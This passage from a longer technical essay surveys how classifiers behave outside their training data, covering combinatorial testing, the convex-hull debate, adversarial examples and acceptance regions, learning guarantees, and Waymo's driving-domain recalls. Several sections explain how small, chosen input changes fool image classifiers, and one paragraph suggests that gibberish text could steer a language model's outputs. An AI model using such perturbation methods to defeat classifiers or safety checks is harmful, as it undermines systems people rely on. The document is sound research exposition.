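Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring rules that a short computer program can express, given all the information the learner already has. They prove that another method can predict better only to the extent that its own code contains information about the data. No computer can carry out the ideal version of their method, though they see some evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it.

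Good test results are evidence that a classifier's assumptions suit the kind of input tested. The theorem implies that applying those assumptions to combinations of a kind that has never occurred requires a further assumption, that the same pattern continues there, which the test results can't justify.

### When only a few variables matter at once

In many real systems, only a few variables seem to interact at a time. This assumption is much weaker than "one variable sets the label" but still very useful. For example, 34 variables with four values each allow 4³⁴, or about 3 × 10²⁰, full combinations. But they form only 561 pairs of variables with 16 value combinations each, or 8,976 in total. Even for triples, the total is only 382,976. Each case contains 561 of the pairwise combinations, so a modest collection of cases can include all 8,976.

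Software testers depend on this arithmetic. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes. Any test with those two settings exposes the fault, whatever the other settings are. Suppose every fault in a program needs at most t particular values to trigger it, and the program passes a set of tests containing every combination of t values. Any fault would have shown up in one of the tests, so the program has no faults anywhere in its input space, and the agreement region is the whole space. This is how 33 tests could replace 17 billion for the system of 34 switches.

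There is fairly good evidence that software failures usually depend on only a few conditions. Kuhn and colleagues drew on 15 years of US medical device recalls. In the 109 cases with enough detail, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 per cent of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. More than 70 per cent of the failures documented for early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. They also analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system. Across all the software they studied, no failure needed more than four to six conditions. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this the interaction rule on its web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, the rule has held in thousands of failure reports.

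Reports describe only failures that somebody ran into, so they could miss a fault that needs twelve conditions, which might sit in a program for years without causing a failure. NIST partly answers this worry by pointing to studies in which tests of four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing had found. Testing only pairs is not always enough. For the expert system that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, testing all pairs of inputs found over 80 per cent of certain planning bugs but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues add that testers can't know in advance how many factors matter, that they must divide continuous variables into bands, and that the method may work less well for software whose faults depend on the order of events.

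The same idea gives a measure of how much of an input space a data set covers. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define t-way coverage as the share of all valid combinations of t values that appear in the data. Another measure is the share of combinations in the test data that are missing from the training data. If a maternity ward's records contain 1,000 different pairs of values and 50 of them are missing from a thyroid clinic's training data, the score is 0.05. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, propose using such comparisons to predict a model's performance. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites their finding that a data set with greater coverage led to a better model.

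Colomb's grid of counts records the same information, but Colomb reads an empty cell as a sign that the combination lies outside the region. A tester would want to fill that cell if the combination is possible.

Coverage is weaker evidence for a learned classifier than for ordinary software. One test reveals a software fault that always appears when two settings coincide, but one training example may not change what a classifier does. Coverage also depends on how the tester divides the input into factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) explains for systems that answer questions about pictures. Suppose a tester can damage the picture in five ways at four levels of severity, and alter the question in five ways at four levels. If the tester treats these as two factors with 20 values each, complete two-way coverage takes 400 tests. Treating type and severity as separate factors for both the picture and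 the question gives four factors, and complete two-way coverage then takes only 25 of those 400 tests. A report could truthfully describe either set as "full pairwise coverage". *TestifAI* (2026) studies combined disturbances of a classifier's input and describes predicting behaviour when many disturbances coincide as the remaining challenge.

Parity is the extreme case in which the assumption fails. If the label depends on whether an odd number of all 34 variables are yes, it could still be either value when any 33 of them are known, and covering every pair, triple or sextuple of variables gives no information about the unseen cases.

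### Functions built from smaller functions

A few pixels cannot determine whether an image shows a cat, so the assumption that the output depends on only a few variables does not fit images directly. It may fit them in steps, where a few neighbouring pixels form an edge, a few edges form an ear, and a few such parts form a cat. Functions with this structure are called compositional. For example, a function of eight variables can be built from four functions that each take two of the variables, two that each combine two of those outputs, and one that combines the final two.

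Eight variables with ten values each allow 100 million combinations. If each of the seven small functions also returns one of ten values, each needs a table of only 100 entries, so 700 entries specify the label for all 100 million cases. Parity has this structure too. A parity of 34 variables is a chain of 33 small functions, each of which outputs whether its two inputs differ. Dependence on many variables is therefore no obstacle if the variables combine in small steps.

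Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and when can deep-but not shallow-networks avoid the curse of dimensionality*, proved a version for neural networks and continuous variables. The curse of dimensionality is the exponential growth in the resources a task needs as the number of variables rises. Let n be the number of variables, ε the largest error allowed, and m a measure of smoothness (how many derivatives of the function stay within bounds). Leaving out constant factors, the number of units a network needs is

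- ε^(−n/m) for smooth functions in general, with one hidden layer of units
- (n − 1) × ε^(−2/m) for functions composed of two-variable steps, with a deep network whose layers match those steps

With 34 variables, an error of 0.1 and m = 1, this comes to 10³⁴ units in the general case and 33 × 100 = 3,300 in the compositional case, where the number of variables is no longer in the exponent. Depth gives no such advantage for functions without compositional structure.

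The error bound holds over the whole input domain, including combinations that never occur, so this result is the most direct theoretical challenge to reasoning from the number of combinations. But the theorem concerns what a network of a given size can represent, and doesn't establish that training will find the right network or how many examples that would take. Training data normally give only the inputs and the final label, so the learner has to infer the intermediate steps, and different steps may fit the same real cases while giving different answers elsewhere.

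Garvan ES1's intermediate conclusions are steps of this kind, and they let a compact set of rules cover a large space. The experts had checked the rules only against patients, so the rules may not be correct throughout that space.

### Inside and outside the convex hull

Image classifiers stay accurate on photographs they have never seen, and in 2021 a debate began over whether that counts as going beyond the training data. The debate centered on a geometric definition in which each image is a point with one coordinate for every pixel value. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For dots on paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Under this definition, a classifier interpolates when a new input lies in the convex hull of its training data and extrapolates when the input lies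 outside.

*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, January 2021) reported that every test image in CIFAR-10 and in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits lies outside the convex hull of the training images. The images' thousands of coordinates help explain this, because they give a new image many directions in which to fall slightly outside the hull. For example, an image is outside if just one pixel is brighter than the same pixel in every training image.

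The test images are only moderately far from the hull. The most distant one is about 3,500 units away, while the average pair of CIFAR-10 training images is 4,838 apart and the furthest pair is 13,621 apart. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values at random, the distances to the hull grew by orders of magnitude. He separates moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training data from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as using a shoe classifier to find tumours in liver scans. His claim that networks extrapolate well covers only the moderate kind. He also trained small networks in different ways on the same two-dimensional data and found that they could all fit the data perfectly and still divide up the area outside the hull differently. The data alone can't resolve this disagreement within a version space.

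Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, generalized the claim nine months later. To vary the number of coordinates, they cropped or shrank images from MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The share of test images inside the hull fell steeply as they added coordinates, and became negligible well before the images reached full size. Replacing pixels with the features a trained network computes did not help. For CIFAR, 92 per cent of test images were inside the hull with 10 of the network's 512 features, 21 per cent with 20, and none with 30. They conclude that current models are almost always extrapolating and that, since the models work well, extrapolation in this sense does not indicate poor performance.

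They support this with a theorem on how many training points are needed before their hull is likely to contain a new one. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, they put the threshold at 2^(d/2)/d. In 100 dimensions that is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion points. This figure is far too low, because the theorem they cite, from Bárány and Füredi's *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988), is about the probability that all the points are corners of the hull, so that none lies inside the hull of the others. With trillions of points, one may well fall inside even if each has only a minute chance.

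Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019) show in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* that if the number of points is about (d/2x)^(d/2), the share of the ball filled by their convex hull approaches e⁻ˣ as d grows. For an even chance of containing a new point, e⁻ˣ must be one half, so x is about 0.69. With d = 100, the formula gives roughly 72⁵⁰, or 10⁹³ points, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The formula is exact only in the limit of large d, so this number is approximate, but the correction strengthens the case of Balestriero and colleagues.

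Balestriero and colleagues found that even data on a single curve fall outside the training points' hull if the curve winds through many dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts this geometric result but disputes its interpretation. If the training points are at the two ends of a curved road, a new point halfway along the road is off the straight line between them, and so outside their hull. Measured by distance along the road, however, it lies between them. Bonnasse-Gahot proposes straightening the curve before applying the hull definition of interpolation.

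To do this, he trained an autoencoder on the 128-unit last hidden layer of several small classifiers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the input from them. He fed the rebuilt activity back into the original classifier to see whether it stayed accurate. Four to eight numbers were enough for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and more accurate networks needed fewer. In that compressed space, nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images, so by the same definition these classifiers were interpolating.

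He also tested whether being inside the hull matters. With 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside it, so he could compare the two groups. An image's distance to its nearest training example predicted a correct answer better than whether the image was inside the hull. Networks did well on images just outside the hull but near a training example, and worse on images inside it but far from any example. This held for most of the networks and distance measures he tried, with some exceptions among networks that performed poorly on CIFAR-10.

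The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that a classifier can correctly label images whose pixel values lie outside the hull of its training data, so neither a count of pixel combinations nor the hull in pixel space marks where its reliability ends. Closeness to the training data in a space the network has learned is a better guide, at least for new images of the same kind. Bonnasse-Gahot measured this closeness only on the ordinary test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. An autoencoder also assigns random noise a position in its learned space, and nothing in its design prevents that position from falling close to the training data.

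## The view that classifiers accept far more inputs than a concept covers

A classifier's reliable region has gaps even right beside its training examples. For almost any photograph that a standard image classifier labels correctly, there is another that looks the same to a person but that the classifier gets wrong. One explanation is that a class's acceptance region, the set of inputs the classifier assigns to that class with high confidence, is vastly larger than the concept it is supposed to match, and so passes close to everything outside that concept.

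### Errors beside correct answers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term adversarial example for an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f return that label:

minimise the length of r, such that f(x + r) = l and x + r is still a valid image

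They could only solve this approximately, but for every image they tried, in every network they studied, they found a change too small to notice. In one set of altered photographs of various things, the network labels every picture "ostrich".

Random changes to an input do far less damage than changes chosen to cause errors. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly.

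The errors also carry over from one network to another, so they can't all be accidents of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit collection and altered test images to mislead the first. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the second network got 43 per cent of the images wrong, compared with under 3 per cent for random noise of the same size.

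A network can do very well on test images and still have errors next to nearly all of them. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, but so widespread that there is one near every image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. A number picked at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being rational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

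Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, show that a classifier could be almost never wrong on random inputs and still have errors arbitrarily close to all of them. In their example, the task is to separate positive from negative numbers, and the classifier gives the right answer for every irrational number and the wrong one for every rational number. They object that nobody has explained why training would produce such a strange rule.

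*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler cause, that networks behave too much like weighted sums. If a score adds up 3,072 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1, then moving every value by 0.01 in the direction its weight favours changes the score by 30.7. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.55. This explains why chosen changes have a much larger effect than random ones, without assuming any pockets. Salvatore and colleagues object that it does not easily explain why attacks that take many small steps work better than single-step attacks, since one step would be enough on a truly linear function.

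### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs or the correct rule for classifying them. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, therefore invented a task for which both are known. Each input is a point with 500 coordinates that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier has to predict which sphere the point is on.

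They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million more. They then searched for errors by moving only along the sphere, so that every point they reached was a valid input with a known correct label. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

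Most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies very close to its equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of the inner sphere and all its errors form a cap around the north pole, the arrangement that keeps them furthest from the average point. On an ordinary globe, this cap would extend about 11 degrees from the pole. In 500 dimensions, it would extend to within about 6 degrees of the equator, so nearly every point on the sphere would be close to an error.

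Gilmer and colleagues turn this into a bound. If μ is the error rate on the inner sphere and n the number of dimensions, then approximately

average distance to the nearest error ≤ z / √n

where z is the number of standard deviations above average that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. An error rate of 1 per cent gives z = 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.10. To double it, the error rate would have to fall to roughly one in 600,000. Even at one in 10 million, the limit is only 0.23. The bound holds for every possible classifier, and the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to it, so their errors were about as far away as their error rates allowed.

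A small error rate and many dimensions are enough to explain this result, without any strange pockets. The result is also a problem for attempts to make a classifier reliable by restricting it to the region of experience. All these errors lie on the spheres, where the real cases are, so even a filter that matched the region perfectly would accept every one of them.

But these errors are avoidable. The correct boundary is a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that can only draw ellipsoids (stretched spheres). With unlimited data, it learned a boundary that makes no mistakes. With only a million examples, 325 of its ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length. The researchers estimated that it still misclassified only about one input in 10²⁰, because the wrong lengths averaged out on a typical input.

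The bound may not hold for photographs either. Handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others, unlike points on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 per cent of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance from the digits to the errors was 1.3. A much larger margin was therefore geometrically possible, so something about the network or its training must explain the difference.

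### Measuring an acceptance region

Salvatore and colleagues look for the explanation in the whole of the acceptance region, including the parts far from any photograph. Their definition, for a class c and images whose D pixel values run from 0 to 1, is

acceptance region of c = {x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

where p(c | x) is the network's confidence that image x belongs to c. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. For ImageNet they lower the threshold to 0.8.

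Researchers can't list every member of such a set, so they sample it. Each sample starts as an image of random noise. A program repeatedly changes all the pixel values slightly in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in the chosen class, and resets any value that leaves the permitted range. It stops when the confidence passes the threshold.

They then estimate in how many independent directions the samples vary. One of their two measures, the participation ratio, starts from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along perpendicular directions:

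participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Variances of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give 9/3 = 3, which matches the three directions in which the points vary equally. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

The other measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In two dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away for a quarter of the points. In 20 dimensions, this happens for only about one point in a million, because nearly all the neighbours are at similar distances. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so the method gives only a lower bound for large regions.

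The estimate of about 3,060 dimensions for the standard CIFAR-10 network is a participation ratio, and the neighbour method gives at least 500. For natural images of one class, the two methods give about 10 and 20. The same contrast appears for larger images and for CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures that scores how well an image matches any given text. Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as accepted if it scored at least 0.6, although a real photograph of a cat typically scores only about 0.3 against a simple description, and white noise about 0.25.

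| Network and class | Pixel values | Participation ratio of accepted images | Participation ratio of natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, scenes such as a bedroom | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
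| CLIP, a string of random letters | 150,528 | over 135,000 | no such images |

The last row is a control, in which Salvatore and colleagues gave CLIP a meaningless string of letters. They found that the images CLIP accepted for the string varied in as many directions as those it accepted for a bedroom, though both sets look like noise to a person.

Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so they conclude that networks accept exponentially more images for each class than people would. They call this mismatch exponential misalignment. It would also explain adversarial examples, because a region that extends in nearly every direction should pass close to any image.

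They illustrate the second step with a simplified model in which the acceptance region is an ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random among images with D pixel values. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's radii, and the second term counts as zero if R is the larger. The sixth comes from the average squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1, which makes the squared distance between two random CIFAR-sized images 3,072/6 = 512. They chose radii between 6 and 30, to match a rough estimate of the real region's volume. A 20-dimensional ellipsoid is then about as far from a random image as another random image would be, at 509. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, they put the squared distance at about 50, though the formula gives about 11 for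 these radii. Either figure is a small fraction of 512.

### Eighteen networks

If this explanation is right, networks that resist adversarial examples better should have acceptance regions with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when a standard set of attacks may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The measured share is an upper limit, because a better attack might fool the network on more images. Most networks high in the ranking are there because of adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples with the correct labels to the training data.

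The prediction held. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network, which has zero robust accuracy, to around 250 for the most robust networks. The squared distance from random noise to the acceptance region rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from real photographs also rose but were slightly shorter. Networks trained on ImageNet showed similar trends.

Some accepted images also became recognisable in more robust networks. A network with 43 per cent robust accuracy had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016 for the ten classes, and all its samples still looked like noise. In a network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and those classes had ratios of 140, 133 and 80. This network's acceptance regions still have far more dimensions than the natural images do, and even in the most robust networks, the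 directions in which accepted images vary most match those of natural images barely better than chance.

Salvatore and colleagues extend their argument to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A decade of work has not eliminated adversarial examples even in a task as simple as naming objects. Making a system behave well across all possible texts and images may be harder still, because that space is also exponentially large. They expect that, for any next word, exponentially many gibberish texts would lead a language model to give that word a high probability, but they did not measure this. The extension from vision to values is an analogy, since misalignment in their experiments means that a network accepts images people would reject, and none of the networks had goals.

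### Dimension, volume and the starting noise

A region can have as many dimensions as image space and still fill very little of it. A cube half as wide as image space in every direction has all 3,072 dimensions but occupies only about one part in 10⁹²⁵ of the space. It would still contain around 10⁶⁴⁷³ different images, so a network could accept vastly more images than a concept covers while rejecting nearly all of image space. Size also matters in the ellipsoid model, where the small distances come from large radii as well as high dimension. If every radius were 1, a full-dimensional ellipsoid would be at a squared distance of 468 from a random image, almost as far away as another random image would be.

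Misclassified inputs can also lie close to an image without filling much of the space around it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show this in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and found an adversarial change for about 90 per cent of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes to each of these images, up to twice the size of the adversarial one. Only 0.17 per cent of the images had an error from any of the random changes. When the random changes were up to five times the size, 2.6 per cent did.

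Sutton and colleagues prove that random noise should rarely cross a nearby flat boundary, because the noise is spread over all the dimensions and very little of it points towards the boundary. With 3,072 dimensions and noise up to twice as large as the smallest adversarial change, a random change would have to be about 28 standard deviations from average to cross. Testing with random noise is therefore a poor way to measure how close the nearest error is.

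The comparison with people is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues compare the images a network would accept with existing photographs, which are only some of the images people would accept. If someone adds faint random noise to all 3,072 values of a cat picture, people still see a cat, so the set of images they would call a cat also extends in 3,072 directions, if only a short way in most of them. A fair comparison would need people to judge images from the whole input space.

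A more serious problem is that the samples began as noise, which varies equally in all directions. A million images of pure noise, never processed by a classifier, would have an estimated participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 130,800 at ImageNet size, very close to what Salvatore and colleagues report for standard networks. Their distance measurements show that these networks accept an image after only a small change to the noise. The samples therefore remain mostly noise, and the figure of 3,060 may largely reflect where the search began. A search that started from plain grey images might give a much lower number.

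Two findings hold despite this objection. First, for any chosen class, a typical image of random noise has an image close to it that the network confidently assigns to that class. This extends what Szegedy and colleagues saw around photographs to the rest of the space. Second, the robust networks started from the same noise but produced samples with far fewer dimensions, so the measure does depend on the network.

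*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) had earlier also found that acceptance regions have very high dimension, without starting from noise. The study used the fact that a random flat slice generally meets a flat set when their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space. In a room, for example, a random line will usually miss another line but will hit a large enough sheet. Fort and colleagues took slices through training images of other classes and searched each slice for an image that the network assigned to the target class with at least 50 per cent confidence. Slices with fewer than 72 of the 3,072 dimensions were typically enough, which puts the acceptance regions above 3,000 dimensions. Choosing the starting images from other distributions made no difference. For curved sets, though, this method measures how wide the set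 looks from the starting image, so it can't determine the set's volume.

Seemingly in contrast, Fort and colleagues also found that networks whose acceptance regions had more dimensions tended to be more accurate and more resistant to random noise and to 15 kinds of image damage. More training data and wider networks also raised the dimension, while training on randomly shuffled labels, which leaves nothing general to learn, lowered it. Averaging the outputs of several networks, however, improved performance while reducing the dimension. The two studies, both of which Fort and Ganguli worked on, are compatible because resisting random damage is a different ability from resisting adversarial changes, and because they used different networks and thresholds. But together they make it hard to treat a high dimension as a fault in itself.

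The correlation across the 18 networks may have other causes. Adversarial training makes networks less confident. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks typically give only 60 to 70 per cent confidence to CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while standard networks often give 95 per cent or more. A 90 per cent threshold therefore includes most real photographs for a standard network but excludes most of them for a robust one. Some of the drop in dimension may come from this stricter test, and setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would help separate that effect from the effect of robustness itself.

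Adversarial training could also produce both results directly. It makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, so a search has to alter the noise more before the network accepts it, and the samples lose more of their original spread. None of the developers had tried to reduce the dimension of the acceptance region. If someone reduced the dimension by another method and robust accuracy rose, the case that dimension is the cause would be much stronger.

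### Patterns that predict but that people do not see

A rival explanation starts from the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary has made the worst change δ that the rules allow:

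useful: the average of y · f(x) is above zero

robustly useful: the average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) is above zero

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary inputs but stops doing so under small adversarial changes. It might be a faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. Training rewards a network for accuracy, whether or not people can see the patterns it uses. An adversarial example may therefore be a picture of a dog with an added pattern that people can't see but that does help predict "cat" in ordinary photographs.

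To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard network mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that everyone sees as a dog might now carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered test images. When they had picked the wrong classes at random, the new network scored 63.3 per cent on CIFAR-10. If the alterations had only exploited meaningless quirks of the first network, it should have done no better than chance, which is 10 per cent.

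They also ran a harder version in which every image of one class received the same wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. A network that relied on the visible shapes would learn to label real dogs as cats and do worse than chance. The network they trained scored 43.7 per cent, against 95.3 per cent for one with normal training, so the invisible changes must have carried information about the real classes.

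In a converse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks that learn from similar data will find similar patterns. Types of network that learned more from the mislabelled images were also more vulnerable to adversarial examples made for the original network.

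If Ilyas and colleagues are right, many adversarial examples occur because the network relies on a pattern that holds in the data but that people don't use. More data from the same source would not remove these errors, because the pattern would still help the network classify ordinary test images. Such patterns would contribute to both the network's accuracy within its distribution and its errors just outside it.

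Salvatore and colleagues accept the evidence but think tolerating such features means giving up on making machine vision work like human vision. They add that robust networks do more than ignore particular features, because the dimension of their whole acceptance region shrinks. This doesn't settle the matter, because a network that stopped using thousands of faint patterns would have fewer ways to raise its confidence, and its acceptance region might shrink for that reason.

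Later work disputes what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to unrelated quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should count as features at all. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general descriptions of images from them alone.

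Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and aren't useful for training a new one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that don't directly use non-robust features, and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of network weights. Removing non-robust features from the training data would not remove these bugs.

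## The view that only the inputs met in use matter, and whether those inputs stay in the region

On this view, only a classifier's error rate on the cases it receives matters, regardless of the size of the attribute space or what the classifier returns for most of it. A thyroid laboratory, for example, could accept everything in the research on adversarial images and keep using its classifier. Nobody adjusts a patient's hormone levels to mislead the software, and the laboratory doesn't receive random combinations of results. If the classifier makes its mistakes only on cases that never arrive, they don't affect the laboratory's work.

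### A guarantee for the cases that arrive

Learning theory supports this view. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which classes of concepts a program can learn in a reasonable number of steps. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, counts that paper among the key works behind the field. In Valiant's framework, the learner only has to be likely to find a rule with a small error on the distribution that supplies the cases, even if it isn't the exact rule.

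Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, proves the guarantee for a finite class of rules, H. Suppose that the correct rule is in H and that the learner picks any rule in H that fits all its m training cases. Let ε be the largest error the user will tolerate and δ the risk of an unlucky sample that the user will accept. The argument then has three steps:

1. A rule with an error above ε labels one random case correctly with probability below 1 − ε. It labels m independent cases correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
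2. H contains at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m cases is below |H| × e^(−εm).
3. This chance is at most δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For example, suppose there are 34 yes-or-no variables, and the correct rule requires some to be yes and others to be no, and ignores the rest. There are 3³⁴ such rules, and the natural logarithm of that number is 37.4. With ε and δ both at 1 per cent, the formula gives (37.4 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 4,200 cases. After seeing 4,200 of the 17 billion possible cases, the learner is 99 per cent likely to have a rule that is right at least 99 per cent of the time. With 9,805 cases, as many as Colomb had, the error limit falls to 0.43 per cent.

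The formula doesn't include the distribution, so the guarantee holds for any distribution, as long as the training cases and the later cases come independently from the same one. But the guarantee still depends on an assumption about structure. If H contained every possible rule, the formula would require about 1.2 trillion cases, about 70 times as many as exist.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one for the agreement region, which covers particular inputs. Here the user learns that the classifier will make few mistakes, but not on which inputs.

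A user who doesn't trust any assumption about H can rely on test data instead. If a classifier is wrong on at least 1 per cent of cases from its usual source, it has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting all of 300 random cases from that source right.

### Weighing mistakes by how often they happen

Mistakes differ in cost as well as frequency. If P(x) is the probability that input x arrives and c(x) is the cost of misclassifying it, then

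expected harm per case = sum of P(x) × c(x) over all inputs the classifier gets wrong

Rare inputs can still matter a lot on this view. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 cases and costs $1 million adds $100 to the average cost per case, while one that happens once in 100 cases and costs $50 adds 50 cents. Developers therefore have a reason to work on rare inputs where mistakes are very expensive, but not on inputs that nobody will ever submit.

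Driverless taxis are perhaps the best evidence for this view. Nobody could list all the scenes a car's cameras might record, and there is no reason to think the car's software would be right about most of them. Yet Waymo's taxis are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to data the company collected over 170 million driverless miles, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

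### Keeping the system inside a stated domain

Operators can also control which inputs arrive. Makers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to drive, such as certain streets, speeds, weather and times of day. A car's inability to cope with snow poses no danger if its operator keeps it off the road when it snows. Unlike Colomb's rules K, which check each case after it arrives, an operational design domain is supposed to keep unsuitable cases from arising.

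Waymo relied on this approach after severe weather in San Antonio. On 20 April 2026, one of its unoccupied cars reached an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, a filing with the US road safety regulator, records that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed and kept going. The same day, Waymo restricted its cars at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It also recalled 3,791 vehicles and began work on a permanent fix.

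This kind of restriction works only when someone knows what to exclude. Waymo added the flood rule only after a car had driven into the water.

In July 2026, Waymo recalled cars that might enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November, California barred the company's cars from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips throughout the US. Roadworks are a normal part of freeway driving, so the stated domain was larger than the reliable region, and Waymo
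 learned where the two differed only after incidents on the road.

### When the mix of cases changes

A moderate change in the mix of cases does limited damage. Suppose that no input becomes more than k times as common as it was in training, and that the correct labels stay the same. No term in the sum for the error can then grow by more than a factor of k, so

error on the new mix ≤ k × error on the old mix

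If a thyroid classifier is wrong on 0.4 per cent of cases, and a new maternity ward makes some kinds of patient up to five times as common, its error rate can't exceed 2 per cent. But if the new mix includes inputs that had no chance of occurring before, that limit no longer applies, and the error rate could be as high as 100 per cent.

A power cut can make k very large. On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost electricity. If one traffic light in 10,000 is normally out, an outage on that scale makes unlit ones more than 3,000 times as common.

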